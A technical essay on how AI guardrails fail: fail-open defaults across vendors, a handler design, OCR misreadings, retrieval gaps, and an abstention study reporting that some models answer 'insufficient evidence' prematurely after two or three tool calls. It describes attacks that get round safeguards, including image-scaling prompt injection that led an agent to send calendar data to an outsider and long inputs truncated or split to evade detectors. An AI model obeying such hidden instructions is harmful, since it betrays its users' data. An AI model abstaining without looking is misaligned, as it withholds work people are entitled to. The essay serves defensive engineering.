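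LiteLLM is a gateway, software that sits between an application and models from many providers. Operators can connect almost any vendor's guardrail to it. As of December 2026, LiteLLM blocks the request on any guardrail error by default, according to LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API*. One setting, `unreachable_fallback`, can let requests through only when the gateway cannot reach the guardrail. Another, `fail_on_error`, can let them through after any error, including a garbled reply. Under either setting, LiteLLM still enforces a valid decision to block. If the guardrail fails while checking the model's answer, failing closed means discarding an answer the model has already finished.

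Fiddler, an AI monitoring company, sells guardrails that connect to LiteLLM. If LiteLLM cannot reach Fiddler's server, it blocks the request. But if the server responds and one of the detectors behind it has timed out, Fiddler fails open unless the operator changes a second setting. If an operator sets only LiteLLM to fail closed, the safeguard will still fail open for faults inside Fiddler's system.

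### The defaults side by side

| Safeguard and date of documentation | Trigger | What happens by default | What the developer or agent receives | Vendor's stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Azure content filter, April 2026 | Filter down or late | Request completes unfiltered | Success code, with an error object in a separate field | None |
| Model Armor on Google's agent platform, October 2026 | Unreachable, internal error, or absent from the region | Platform skips the check and continues | Screening results only if Cloud Logging is on | High availability |
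| Model Armor called directly, August 2026 | Text over a filter's token limit, no match found | The developer's own code decides | `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` | None |
| OpenAI Guardrails library, November 2025 | Check fails to run | Program continues | The same `False` as for a clean check | None |
| LiteLLM guardrail API, December 2026 | Any guardrail error | Gateway blocks the request | An error | A guardrail is usually a security control |
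| Claude Code auto mode, November 2026 | No verdict from the server | Action does not run | A denial that may name the cause | Not running an unreviewed action |
| Codex Auto-review, May 2026 | Review fails or times out | Action does not run | A separate status for timeouts | None |

### Why the defaults differ

Microsoft and OpenAI give no reason for their choices here, so any explanation has to rely partly on how the products work. Seven cases from five vendors are also too few to establish an industry-wide pattern.

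The most informative comparisons are within a single company. OpenAI continues after a failed check in a library that developers use mainly to screen text, but stops in Codex, where a command can delete files or send them to a stranger. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in Claude Code. If the classifier is unavailable to review the work of a subagent (a helper that takes on part of a task), Claude Code still delivers the subagent's report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. The report is text, and any risky action the main agent takes after reading it still needs its own review, whereas there may be no later check to catch a mistake in an unreviewed command.

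H is usually higher for an action with side effects than for text on a screen. But a chatbot's answer to a person in a suicidal crisis can do irreversible damage, and there is no second check before the person reads it. An operator who accepts a fail-open default because "it's only chat" is assuming that its users aren't vulnerable in this way.

LiteLLM does not fit the division between text and actions, because it mostly handles text and still fails closed. A better explanation is that the operator added the guardrail deliberately. Acteon's *LLM guardrails*, documentation for a small open-source project that also fails closed, says that people who switch on a safety check expect it to block when it cannot run. According to LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard*, LiteLLM's connection to the filter of that name returns an error by default "instead of sending unscanned content to the model". Azure's filter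 is part of the service, so failing closed would also cut off customers who never asked for the filter. However, this explanation does not account for OpenAI's Guardrails library, which developers also install deliberately but which fails open.

The vendor's exposure to outages probably matters too. If Azure's filter failed closed, every filter outage would also take down Microsoft's model service, and customers would blame Microsoft. Failing open keeps the service up but leaves developers and their users with the risk of unfiltered text. LiteLLM has less at stake because the guardrail that breaks often belongs to someone else. None of these companies gives this as a reason, but the conflict of interest is the same one the document assistant's operator has when it bears only a tenth of the harm from a bad letter.

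A chat user can resend a message just as an agent can retry a command, so the bigger difference is how much work can continue while the safeguard is down. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports an illustrative sample of Codex use inside OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. If the reviewer had been down throughout, about 7% of the actions would have stopped. The disruption could be greater, since a task may be impossible to finish without the one command that needs approval. By contrast, if a filter that checks every chat message went down and failed closed, every message would stop.

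Fail-closed defaults also have to be tolerable, or people will remove them. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex's earlier approval prompts frustrated users so much that some switched to Full Access mode, which has no sandbox, or allowed every command beginning with "python". A reviewer that keeps timing out could plausibly lead users to do the same. Codex and Claude Code reduce this risk by leaving routine actions unreviewed. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the aim as keeping routine work moving while stopping higher-risk actions.

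Given the consequences worked out earlier, Azure's choice to let text through is defensible for ordinary chat and accidental outages, and the error object lets developers override it if the consequences differ for their application. Returning the same value for a failed check as for a clean one is much harder to defend, because the developer then can't tell that the check failed.

### A handler that keeps the results apart

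Developers can learn from sample code to make a skipped check look like a passed one. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, publishes code for connecting its filter to LiteLLM. When the filter is unreachable and the operator has chosen to fail open, the code returns the status "allow" and an empty list of findings. It logs a warning that the filter did not inspect the traffic, but the calling program gets a response that looks clean.

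The pseudocode below separates the result of each check from the decision about the letter.

```
REQUIRED = [prompt_injection, harmful_content, personal_data]
refuse to start if REQUIRED is empty

function run_check(check, item):
    if check cannot read item.type:    return SKIPPED, "unsupported type"
    try:
        reply = check.call(item, timeout = 5 seconds)
    on timeout:                        return ERROR, "timeout"
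    on any other failure:              return ERROR, "call failed"

    if reply is "match found":         return HARMFUL, reply.category
    if reply is "skipped":             return SKIPPED, reply.reason
    if reply is "no match found":      return CLEAN, none
    otherwise:                         return ERROR, "unrecognised reply"

function decide(item):
    for each check in REQUIRED:
        results[check] = run_check(check, item)
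        if results[check] is a timeout:
            results[check] = run_check(check, item)      # one retry

    if any result is HARMFUL:          action = BLOCK
    else if every result is CLEAN:     action = PASS
    else:                              action = DEFAULT_FOR[item.kind]

    write_log(item.id, fingerprint(item), results, action)
    return action, results
```

The operator records the choice between failing open and failing closed in `DEFAULT_FOR`. It might be set to PASS for casual chat, HOLD for a scanned letter and BLOCK for a command that deletes files. The handler uses this default only when no check found harm and at least one returned no verdict, so an error in one filter cannot cancel a block from another.

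The loop goes through the list of required checks because a loop over the returned results would miss a check that never ran. The startup test guards against an empty list of checks. In Python and many other languages, "every result is clean" is true of an empty list, so a handler with no checks configured would pass everything.

ERROR and SKIPPED need separate values because they have different remedies. A retry may fix a timeout, but it won't fix a letter that is too long. LiteLLM applies similar logic to its optional retries, resending a check after a timeout or a lost connection but not after a refused connection or an HTTP error. Each retry gets the full timeout again, so one retry with a five-second timeout can hold up a user for ten seconds.

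A guardrail should never be retried because it judged a prompt harmful. LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* lets an operator list the same guardrail twice, so that it runs again if the first run fails, and recommends this for timeouts and rate limits. "Fail" in that tool appears to cover a flagged prompt as well as a broken check. If so, a prompt flagged on the first run could pass on the second.

The developer has to translate each vendor's response into these values. Azure's error object becomes ERROR, and Model Armor's `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` becomes SKIPPED. With OpenAI's Guardrails library, the developer has to turn on strict mode and record its exception as ERROR, because the value returned by default doesn't distinguish an error from a completed check.

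The fingerprint, a short code computed from the content, ties a verdict to the exact text that the filter read. If a component of the document assistant rewrote or translated a letter after the check, the verdict would be out of date. The same problem arises in Claude Code when a hook, a script that the user has installed, changes a command after the server has reviewed it. Claude Code can then deny the command because the review does not cover what would run.

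### What to log and when to raise an alarm

For every check, the log should record the filter's name and version, the result, the reason for any error or skip, the time taken, the length of the content and what happened to the request. What happened to the request needs its own field because the system may pass or block content after a timeout, and only content that passed may need review later. If the operator keeps that content, it can scan it again once the filter recovers, which is too late to prevent harm but can still reveal it.

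LiteLLM's *Guardrails* describes an optional list, returned with a response, that covers much of this. The list gives each guardrail's status and duration, and it is empty when none ran. A dashboard should show an empty list as "not examined". Streaming responses do not include the list, so an operator who streams has to rely on the server's logs.

One failed scan can also prevent another. LiteLLM has a monitoring-only mode that scans requests and responses after the fact. If the request scan fails or finds something that would have led to a block, the gateway by default does not scan the response. The operator then has no record of how the model answered, which may be the most important thing to know about a flagged request.

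Ordinary uptime monitoring will not detect a fail-open filter that has stopped working, because every request still succeeds. A better measure is the share of requests that went ahead without a verdict from every required check. Suppose the document assistant receives 100,000 letters a day at an even rate and the filter is down for ten minutes. About 694 letters go unexamined, which is 0.7% of the day's total and easy to overlook in a daily report. The share measured over five minutes would reach 100%, so an alarm set at around 1% would catch the outage almost at once.

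Skips need a different alarm because they do not arrive in a burst when a server crashes, and a few padded letters from one account would barely change the overall skip rate. Counting skips per sender is more likely to reveal them.

Fail-closed filters need monitoring too, although users will usually complain first. Acteon counts all failed checks in one counter, whether or not the action then goes ahead, so the count reflects the filter's health regardless of which default the operator chose. LiteLLM logs every request that passes because of an error at its highest severity, with identifiers that let the operator trace the call. Trębacz and colleagues say OpenAI monitors several measures for Auto-review, including approval rates, added delay and user overrides, but they don't list how often a review fails or times out. A rising failure rate might show up in those measures only indirectly,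 as slower work or fewer approvals.

Fiddler's *LiteLLM guardrails* warns that LiteLLM versions before 1.91.0 accept the `fail_on_error` setting but silently ignore it, which logs cannot reveal. LiteLLM already failed closed, so an operator who had chosen to fail open would have discovered the problem during an outage, when the gateway refused every request. The reliable way to learn a safeguard's default is to make it fail in a test environment, using a wrong address, a reply it cannot parse and a letter over the limit, and to see what gets through. Between tests, operators can check the live service by sending it a harmless phrase every few minutes that the filter should always block.

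## When images, speech and documents are misread

A timeout or an unsupported file gives the developer an error to handle. If text recognition misreads a letter, there is no error and the handler above records CLEAN, so the operator needs some other sign of trouble from the software.

### How text recognition scores its own output

In most text-recognition programs, a detector draws boxes around areas that look like text, and a recogniser reads each box. At each position in a line, the recogniser computes a probability for every character it supports and usually picks the most likely one. The program combines the probabilities of the chosen characters into a score for each word, and often averages the word scores into a score for the page. Vision-language models write out the text piece by piece, and each piece's probability depends on the text so far as well as the image. A word can therefore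 score highly because it fits the sentence, even if the image barely supports it.

Vendors disagree about what confidence scores mean. Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores* says that a prediction with a score of 0.95 is likely to be correct 19 times out of 20. LandingAI warns that the score from its document parser "is not a probability of correctness". Some services return no score. Mistral AI's *Document AI OCR processor* offers scores by page, block or word, but the version of Mistral's reader on Azure has no documented field for them, according to an answer on the Microsoft Q&A forum. An operator who moved to Azure could lose the scores while still using Mistral's reader.

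Scores cover only the text that the program found. If the detector misses a line, or the recogniser reads it as blank, the line adds no words and no score. Jayaraman (2026), in *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, describes this fault in a phone app that photographs a prescription, reads it, and uses a small language model to list the medicines. The app cut out each line of text with an upright rectangle. On sloping handwriting the rectangle was mostly empty, and the recogniser read some of these lines as blank.

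Jayaraman tested the app on 49 photographs of 15 invented prescriptions. In the hastiest handwriting, only 1 of 15 drug names was readable in the recognised text, yet 6 of the 9 photographs passed the app's check on average confidence. After Jayaraman tilted the rectangles to follow the lines, all 15 names were readable, but the number of photographs that passed barely changed, falling from 6 to 5.

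Average word confidence also hides a small illegible passage. Extend's *OCR word confidence on parse chunk and block metadata* describes a parser that returns both the lowest and the average word score for each region, and a null value where it has no word scores. Code should treat the null as "not examined". Relying on the lowest score can cause false alarms, since long letters almost always contain an odd word. If one word in 1,000 scores low for harmless reasons, 39% of 500-word letters will contain at least one. Several low-scoring words in a row are a better sign of an illegible passage.

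For applications that are sensitive to false positives, AWS's *Best Practices* recommends a minimum score, below which the program discards the result or flags it for closer human review. It suggests that 50% may be enough for archiving handwritten notes, while financial decisions may need 90% or more. Discarding low-scoring results makes sense for a database that should not hold wrong entries, but in a safeguard it removes the words that the software could not read. Suppose a letter has 95 words that score 0.98 and five that score 0.30. Dropping the five doubtful words raises the average from 0.946 to 0.98, so the letter seems better read, and the classifier never receives the missing words.

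Missing text is easier to notice on a form, where the operator knows what should be there. In an example from AWS, a form goes to a human reviewer if the mailing address has a confidence score below 99% or if the software finds no address at all. But a high score is weak evidence that a space is really empty, because Microsoft says to expect high confidence for an empty table cell if that cell was usually empty in the training documents. Letters have no list of expected fields, but the operator of the document assistant could compare the marks on the page with the area that the text boxes cover. A page with a large block of uncovered marks should count as not examined.

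### Fluent text that is not on the page

Newer text-recognition programs make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes can be harder to spot. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 17 open-source programs on 175 microfilm scans from the archives of Uruguay's dictatorship. With its reasoning mode on, the vision-language model Qwen 3.6 got 1.72% of characters wrong on the median page, compared with 11.86% for the older program Tesseract. But Qwen's average error rate was 11.17%, because it failed badly on a minority of pages.

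Most of the vision-language models that Gardella and colleagues show wrote plausible words for a region with no recoverable text, even though the prompt told them not to invent missing text and to mark unreadable passages. Some models skipped large parts of a page or got stuck repeating themselves. In lists of names, models added people who were not in the document. They also replaced one person or country with another, mostly where the page was clearly legible, so a check on image quality would not have helped. Such substitutions barely raise the error rate, since a wrong ten-letter name on a page of 2,000 characters adds at most half a percentage point.

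When Tesseract fails on a blurred page, it often produces strings that match no dictionary, which a simple test for real words can flag. That test misses the error when a system invents fluent sentences instead.

A model's confidence scores only partly indicate when it has misread an input. *Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2025) examines when vision-language models should decline to answer questions about text in images and video. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered only if the average probability of the words in its answer met a cutoff, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining 66% to 68% of the time on four benchmarks. Of the answers it gave, 62% to 73% were correct. Asking the model to rate its own answer from 1 to 5 did worse on all four benchmarks, with 54% to 65% of decisions right.

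Yao and colleagues did better with probes, small classifiers that they trained on the model's internal activity. The best probes improved the share of right decisions by an average of 7.6% over the best other method, and the most useful signals came from the model's middle layers. The models they tested are now old, but the result suggests that a model's internal state can contain evidence of a misreading that doesn't show in its output probabilities. Operators can use this evidence only if they have access to the internal state, which most commercial services don't provide.

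Training can also make a model less likely to invent content when it reads a damaged document. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of degraded identity cards, invoices and prescriptions, and a fairly small model trained to rely on what was visible. The model beat GPT-4o by about 28 percentage points on accuracy without invented content. This is a reason to test several document-reading systems on damaged pages, since their ranking on clean pages may not hold.

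A classifier can also give a confident verdict on a page that contains no document. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a widely used set of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories. Some pages are placeholders that read "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", and most of these are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers they trained on the original labels classed all 54 placeholders in the test set as advertisements. If a file service replaced a letter it could not display with a similar notice, a safety classifier would probably score the notice as harmless, and the log would show a successful check of the letter even though no component had opened it.

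### How reading errors reach the verdict

Many recognition errors are swaps between characters that look alike, such as "S" and "5" or "B" and "8". In tests of three engines on ten fonts, *Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters* (2026) attributed 41.2% of recognition failures to visual similarity. Its correction method could address 169 of 314 errors. The rest included missing, extra and merged characters, such as "rn" read as "m". A filter that searches for exact words misses a word with one wrong character. A trained classifier may still recognise the word, but the misspelling splits it into fragments that were probably rare in the classifier's training data.

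How much these errors matter depends on the task that follows. *OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested systems that search a collection of documents and answer questions from what they find. Its benchmark, OHRBench, has 8,561 page images and 8,498 questions. The systems' answers scored 36.1 on average with a correct transcription and 31.1 with the best automatic one, a loss of 14%. When reading errors affected more than 60% of the questions, most search methods and language models lost nearly half of their performance.

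Character accuracy did not reliably predict these losses. The parser MinerU produced text closer to the original than Marker did, but searches of Marker's text recovered more of the evidence (56.6 against 50.1). OHRBench measures answers, and misreadings may affect safety verdicts more or less than they affect answers. The sensible way to test a safeguard is to run harmful and harmless sample letters through the actual reader and count how often the classifier's verdict changes.

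PDF files add the problem of reading order. A PDF typically stores characters with their positions on the page, and a parser has to work out which comes next. Even if it gets every character right, it may join half of one sentence to half of another in a two-column letter and pass the result to the classifier. Word scores would not reveal the mistake. On OHRBench questions that required joining paragraphs correctly, the reader with the best overall score got 8.8, compared with 18.7 for the correct transcription. MinerU, which orders paragraphs by rules, got 17.8, but it got only 9.3 on questions about charts, compared with 32.9 for the correct transcription.

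A safeguard that misreads a document's layout can introduce errors. Jayaraman's app had rules that removed medicines the recognised text did not support. These rules and the check on average confidence together cut wrongly named medicines from 45 to 1, and the rules removed no correct ones. Another rule replaced the model's figures for frequency and duration with numbers found within 50 characters of the drug's name. On a prescription with several lines, that distance could reach the next medicine, and in one case the rule changed a correct five-day course to three days. Across three test versions of the app, the rule introduced seven of the eight dosing errors on correctly named medicines.

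Speech recognition has similar weak points. The software has to separate speech from other sound, so a sentence spoken under loud music may produce no words and no confidence score. A transcript also leaves out tone. *ToxicTone* (2025), which presents a dataset of toxic Mandarin speech, found that classifiers using sound and emotional cues as well as words did significantly better than those using words alone. Even a word-perfect transcript with high confidence can therefore be poor evidence for a safeguard that judges only transcripts.

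### When the safeguard and the model read different versions

A safeguard can read its input correctly and still give a useless verdict, because the main model may receive a different version of the file. For example, AI systems often shrink large images before passing them to a model, which blends or drops pixels. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images that look harmless at full size but display hidden instructions once shrunk. The security company demonstrated the problem on several Google products, including the Gemini command-line tool, and on the AI service Genspark.

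In the command-line demonstration, the user saw a harmless picture while the model received instructions, and the tool then sent the user's calendar data to an outsider. The connected service approved every action automatically, so nothing stopped the transfer. A filter that checked the full-size upload would have been checking the same harmless picture the user saw.

Long text can cause a similar mismatch. Commercial services may report that a letter exceeded their limit, but a classifier that an operator runs itself may cut the letter short without reporting it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) ran 14 prompt-injection detectors, mostly following their documentation. Ten of them cut long inputs to their maximum length, which ranges from 512 to 2,048 tokens. Pages in OHRBench averaged 1,034 tokens, so a 512-token detector would read about half of an average page and return an ordinary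 score for the whole letter.

Even the way a prompt is cut can matter. The documented method for one detector, Prismor, cuts the prompt after the program adds the detector's formatting, which removes the marker where the detector's answer should begin. *Passing the Test You Trained On* shortened only the text, not the formatting, to keep that marker in place.

The other four detectors split long text into pieces and use the highest score. This covers the whole text, but each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm. A 20-page letter at OHRBench's average page length needs 41 pieces of 512 tokens. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and these errors are independent, it will flag 34% of such letters even when they are harmless. An operator who set the threshold on short messages would have to raise it, and would then miss more harmful pieces. Splitting can also fail when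 no single piece looks harmful, as *Prompt Overflow* (He, 2026) showed for several widely used guardrails.

Some safeguards never receive part of the input. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) used images with no content to study what deployed guardrails check. It points out that adding a visual safety signal to a system does not expand the range of inputs the existing classifier processes. If the assistant accepts images but its classifier accepts only text, the system needs either a text version of the image for the classifier or a replacement classifier that accepts images.

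### Judging what the model will receive

The natural defence is to prepare the file before checking it. The operator shrinks the image, extracts the text and cuts it to length, sends the result to the safeguard, and then gives the model the same version. The fingerprint in the log should identify that version, not the original upload.

Operators can do this only for steps they control. If a vendor shrinks images on its own servers, the operator may not know which method it uses. Trail of Bits had to work out the methods from test images. It recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads so that images don't need shrinking, and showing users a preview of what the model receives if a system does alter an image. A preview helps little when an agent runs unattended, and an operator that handles thousands of letters cannot look at each one.

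A safeguard can receive the right image and still misjudge it. *ProGuard* (2025) found that Llama Guard models performed notably worse on images, and on images combined with text, than on text alone. Newer guardrails have narrowed the gap. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes a guardrail that takes text, images, video and audio directly. Its smaller version had an F1 score of 83.75% for harmful text prompts, close to the 84.33% of the best text-only guardrail in the comparison, so a guardrail can accept more types of input without losing much accuracy on text.

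Two models given the same damaged text may not interpret it equally well. In OHRBench, the larger of two Qwen models answered correctly from damaged text more often than the smaller one. Guardrails are often much smaller than the models they protect, to keep delays and costs down. An assistant might therefore recover an instruction from garbled words that its classifier scores as harmless.

A stricter design gives the assistant only the text that the safeguard has checked and withholds the original image. Hidden instructions that text recognition missed then never reach the assistant, and any that it garbled reach the assistant only in that form. But the assistant also loses everything else that text recognition fails to capture, which MinerU's score on charts suggests can be most of a chart. This may be worthwhile for typed letters, but it would defeat the purpose of uploading a page of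 blood-test graphs.

Giving the safeguard and the assistant the same version of an input does not help when the misreading itself causes the harm. If both read "6 days" on a prescription as "60 days", their agreement does not protect the patient.

### Refusing an input before judging it

A quality gate checks whether an input is clear enough to classify and rejects it if not. This is a fail-closed default, but the user can recover by taking another photograph. The gate is meant to keep the classifier from labeling inputs it can't read reliably, so its value depends on how well it separates readable inputs from unreadable ones.

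Jayaraman's app asks for a new photograph when average confidence is below 0.87. The published rates imply that this check accepted 36 of the 49 photographs, including 15 in which the drug name was unreadable. It rejected 13 photographs, all of handwriting, although six were readable. It accepted all 22 photographs of typed sheets. A simpler test, which accepts any photograph in which the software finds at least one prescription line, would have rejected 15 photographs, all unreadable, including 11 that the confidence check accepted.

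| Gate | Accepted | Accepted but unreadable | Rejected but readable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence of at least 0.87 | 36 | 15 | 6 |
| At least one prescription line found | 34 | 7 | 0 |
| Average confidence, threshold retuned to about 0.91 | 20 | 0 | 7 |

The last row shows that the average had some value, since a slightly stricter threshold would have kept out every unreadable photograph and rejected only one additional readable photograph. But Jayaraman designed the comparison after inspecting the photographs, and all the handwriting came from one person. The 95% interval for the share of readable photographs that the stricter gate rejects is 0% to 62%. The table shows that gates need testing more clearly than it shows which gate is best.

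A confidence gate can also limit the gains from a better image-reading model. Jayaraman later rebuilt the app with the tilted rectangles, several smaller changes and a larger model that could read images. The share of medicines found rose from 8% to 67%, whereas the tilted rectangles alone had raised it to 16%. By then the gate was the main limit on performance, because it rejected photographs before they reached the larger model. Replacing the system that reads the images is therefore a reason to test the gate again.

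Medical screening has faced the same problem. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used a deep-learning system to detect diabetic eye disease. They found that social and physical conditions in the clinics affected the system's performance, the nurses' work and the patients. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* says the purpose of such fieldwork is to learn how algorithms could help, "or even inadvertently hinder, assessment and diagnosis".

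Accuracy studies can miss this burden. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared an algorithm with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them gradable. Suppose a clinic photographs 100 patients, a gate rejects 20 of the photographs, and the system grades 95% of the rest correctly. A study could truthfully report 95% accuracy, although only 76 of the 100 patients have a correct result. The 20 patients whose photographs were rejected need another photograph or a specialist appointment, which may mean a long journey and a day without pay. Jayaraman's study avoids this gap by counting every medicine in a rejected photograph as missed.

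An ungradable photograph may also be a sign of illness. Diabetes raises the risk of cataract, a clouding of the lens that can spoil a photograph of the retina behind it. Patients whose images are ungradable may therefore be more likely than others to need treatment, and retaking the photograph will not clear the lens. An attacker who blurs harmful letters also makes unreadable inputs more likely to be the ones that matter, but here nobody intends to deceive. If a clinic treated ungradable images as healthy, it would miss some of the people it most needs to find. If it only asked those patients to come back, it would rely on their being able to return.

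### Disagreement between readers, and errors without a signal

Besides low scores and parser errors, a default can act on disagreement between two readers. *Consensus Entropy* (2025) reports that when several vision-language models read the same image, they converge on correct readings but make different errors. Its method uses disagreement to identify difficult images and send them to a stronger model. Gardella and colleagues saw the same effect on the unreadable region of microfilm, where different models invented different words. The operator of the document assistant could hold any letter on which two readers disagree.

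Comparing the two transcripts character by character would hold far too many letters. On Gardella and colleagues' scans, Qwen 3.6 and Tesseract had median error rates about ten percentage points apart, so their transcripts of a typical page must differ in many places that have no bearing on safety. A more useful check runs the classifier on both transcripts and holds the letter if the verdicts differ. It also compares names, numbers and negations separately where those matter. This takes more time and computing power. Jayaraman's upgraded app, which reads prescription lines a second time with the larger model, takes 61 seconds per photograph, up from about 12.

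How much a second reader helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. If each misreads 5% of harmful letters as harmless and their errors are independent, 0.25% of harmful letters get past both. If the second reader repeats half of the first reader's errors, 2.5% get past both, ten times as many. Models with similar training may fill a gap in the text with the same likely phrase. Gardella and colleagues suggest that traditional text recognition and vision-language models may fail in different places, though they say this needs more experiments. Pairing one of each is a reasonable starting point, and the operator can measure how often their errors overlap on letters with known contents.

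No default can catch a confident misreading if there is only one reader or if both readers make the same mistake. An operator can still estimate how often such misreadings happen by regularly submitting damaged copies of letters whose contents it knows, including some that the safeguard should block.

The remaining protection has to come after the system has judged the input. Trail of Bits regards limits on what a model can do as a stronger defence than any check on images, and recommends that text inside an image should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. Jayaraman's app similarly shows each medicine as a suggestion and creates a reminder only if the user accepts it. The user can check the suggestion against the paper prescription, which does not depend on the software's reading.

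## When retrieval returns missing, weak or outdated evidence

A safeguard can read a letter correctly and still lack the facts needed to judge it. Many AI systems get such facts by retrieval, in which they search a collection of documents or records and pass the results to a model or a rule. When a language model writes its answer from the results, developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

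A safety pipeline uses retrieval in two ways, and an empty result means something different in each. It can fetch evidence for an answer, as when the document assistant looks up a patient's records before explaining a hospital letter. It can also fetch whatever the safeguard checks against, such as a company rule, a list of blocked websites or a database of known illegal images.

### What an empty result means

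*Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a doctor who asks about a patient's medicines, diet and allergic reactions after knee surgery. The first search finds the medicines and diet but no mention of allergies. The patient may have had no reaction, or a nurse may have written "rash" in a file that the search skipped. A model that answered "no allergic reactions" would be presenting a failed search as a medical fact. Google's system uses an extra agent to compare the results with the question and start a new search for words such as "rashes". The system answered 90.1% of a set of multi-step questions correctly, but this figure does not show how many of the remaining responses were wrong answers and how many were abstentions.

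Finding no match in a list of known harmful material is more reassuring, provided the list was available to search. Online platforms look for known images of child sexual abuse by computing a short code, or hash, from each file and comparing it with a database. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Separating fact from fiction* describes this check as the question "is this number in the database". Tech Coalition's *Understanding CSAM detection* notes that hash matching cannot identify new material that nobody has hashed, which is why companies may add classifiers and other tools.

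Suppose 0.1% of the images uploaded to a service are harmful and the list contains 60% of those. An image with no match then has about a 0.04% chance of being harmful. If the list failed to load, no image matches, and the chance stays at 0.1%. With H at 2,000 and B at 1, the threshold for blocking is about 0.05%. The operator should therefore pass an unmatched image if the list loaded and block it if the list did not, even though the result is "no match" in both cases.

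To test whether the list loaded, a program can look up a dummy entry that should always match. The lookup can succeed even if only part of the list loaded, so the program should also compare the number of entries with the publisher's count. If either test fails, the program should log the image as not examined.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommend basing access decisions on permission rather than exclusion. Similarly, an agent that searches for rules should act only if it finds one that permits the action, so that it stops if the search fails.

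*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) distinguishes two causes of an "insufficient evidence" verdict in automated fact-checking. Either the model that judges the claim abstained, or a validation rule overrode the model's verdict. An operator whose logs record only the final verdict can't tell which happened, and could spend weeks improving the search when the rule was at fault.

### Sufficient context

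A search can also return text that is on the right subject but does not answer the question. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, use the example of a question that asks which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the 404 "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage that explains what the error means is highly relevant but does not name the laboratory.

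*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question as having sufficient context if and only if the retrieved text supports some plausible answer to it. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. Because the definition does not require the answer to be true, a program can apply it without knowing the right answer, but a false document can also pass.

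Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and texts by hand, marking whether each text gave enough context to answer its question. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 93% of their labels. When they tested five models on the same pairs, the models abstained at least half of the time on the 45% with insufficient context, but still gave many wrong answers.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
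| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |

These rows are based on 52 questions, so each question shifts a score by about two percentage points and the ranking is rough. On larger public datasets, the models often answered wrongly instead of abstaining. Retrieval made them less likely to abstain, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of that drop is intended, since the documents often contained the answer. Gemma's results are more worrying because it answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones, although the questions with insufficient documents may also have been harder.

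Joren and colleagues advise against the simplest remedy, abstaining whenever the context is insufficient, because models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, helped by what they had learned in training, by clues in the text or by luck on yes/no questions. Their alternative, *selective generation*, uses a smaller model's rating of whether the context is sufficient and the answering model's confidence in its own answer to predict whether that answer will be wrong. The operator chooses how high the predicted risk must be before the system abstains. Among the questions the system answered, this method raised the share answered correctly by 2% to 10% compared with using confidence alone. It made no difference for Gemma on the dataset where that model was least accurate.

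An operator may still prefer the simple remedy when someone must be able to check the answer. For example, if a model guesses a drug dose, the pharmacist has no document to check it against, even if the guess is correct.

Joren and colleagues also tried to train a small Mistral model to abstain. They replaced a fifth of the training answers with "I don't know", choosing examples with insufficient context. On one dataset, the training instead reduced abstentions from 11.8% to 2.2% of questions and raised wrong answers from 59.4% to 74.8%.

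### What newer models do

The models in that study date from 2024, and the best current ones are much better at recognising missing evidence. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarthRecord*, gave twelve AI agents decades of raw satellite data and asked how the land had changed. For 12 of the 238 questions, the satellites had too few clear views to support a conclusion. Each agent tried these 12 questions three times. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered "insufficient evidence" in all 36 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 35, but Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 5.

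Abstaining too early is now also a problem. On 41 answerable questions that required mapping what was on the ground, GPT-6 Astra and two other OpenAI models responded "insufficient evidence" in 46% to 67% of runs. They typically stopped after two or three tool calls, mostly without looking at an image. When they did answer, they were right 85% to 98% of the time. A safeguard should therefore check how much an agent searched before accepting that evidence is lacking.

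An operator also cannot rely on the reason a model gives. On *EviBench* (Shan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026), a test of questions about products sold on livestreams, GPT-5.5 abstained in 97% of the cases where it should have and in 16% of those where it should not have. But it correctly classified the evidence as complete, incomplete but sufficient, insufficient or conflicting in only 38.5% of cases.

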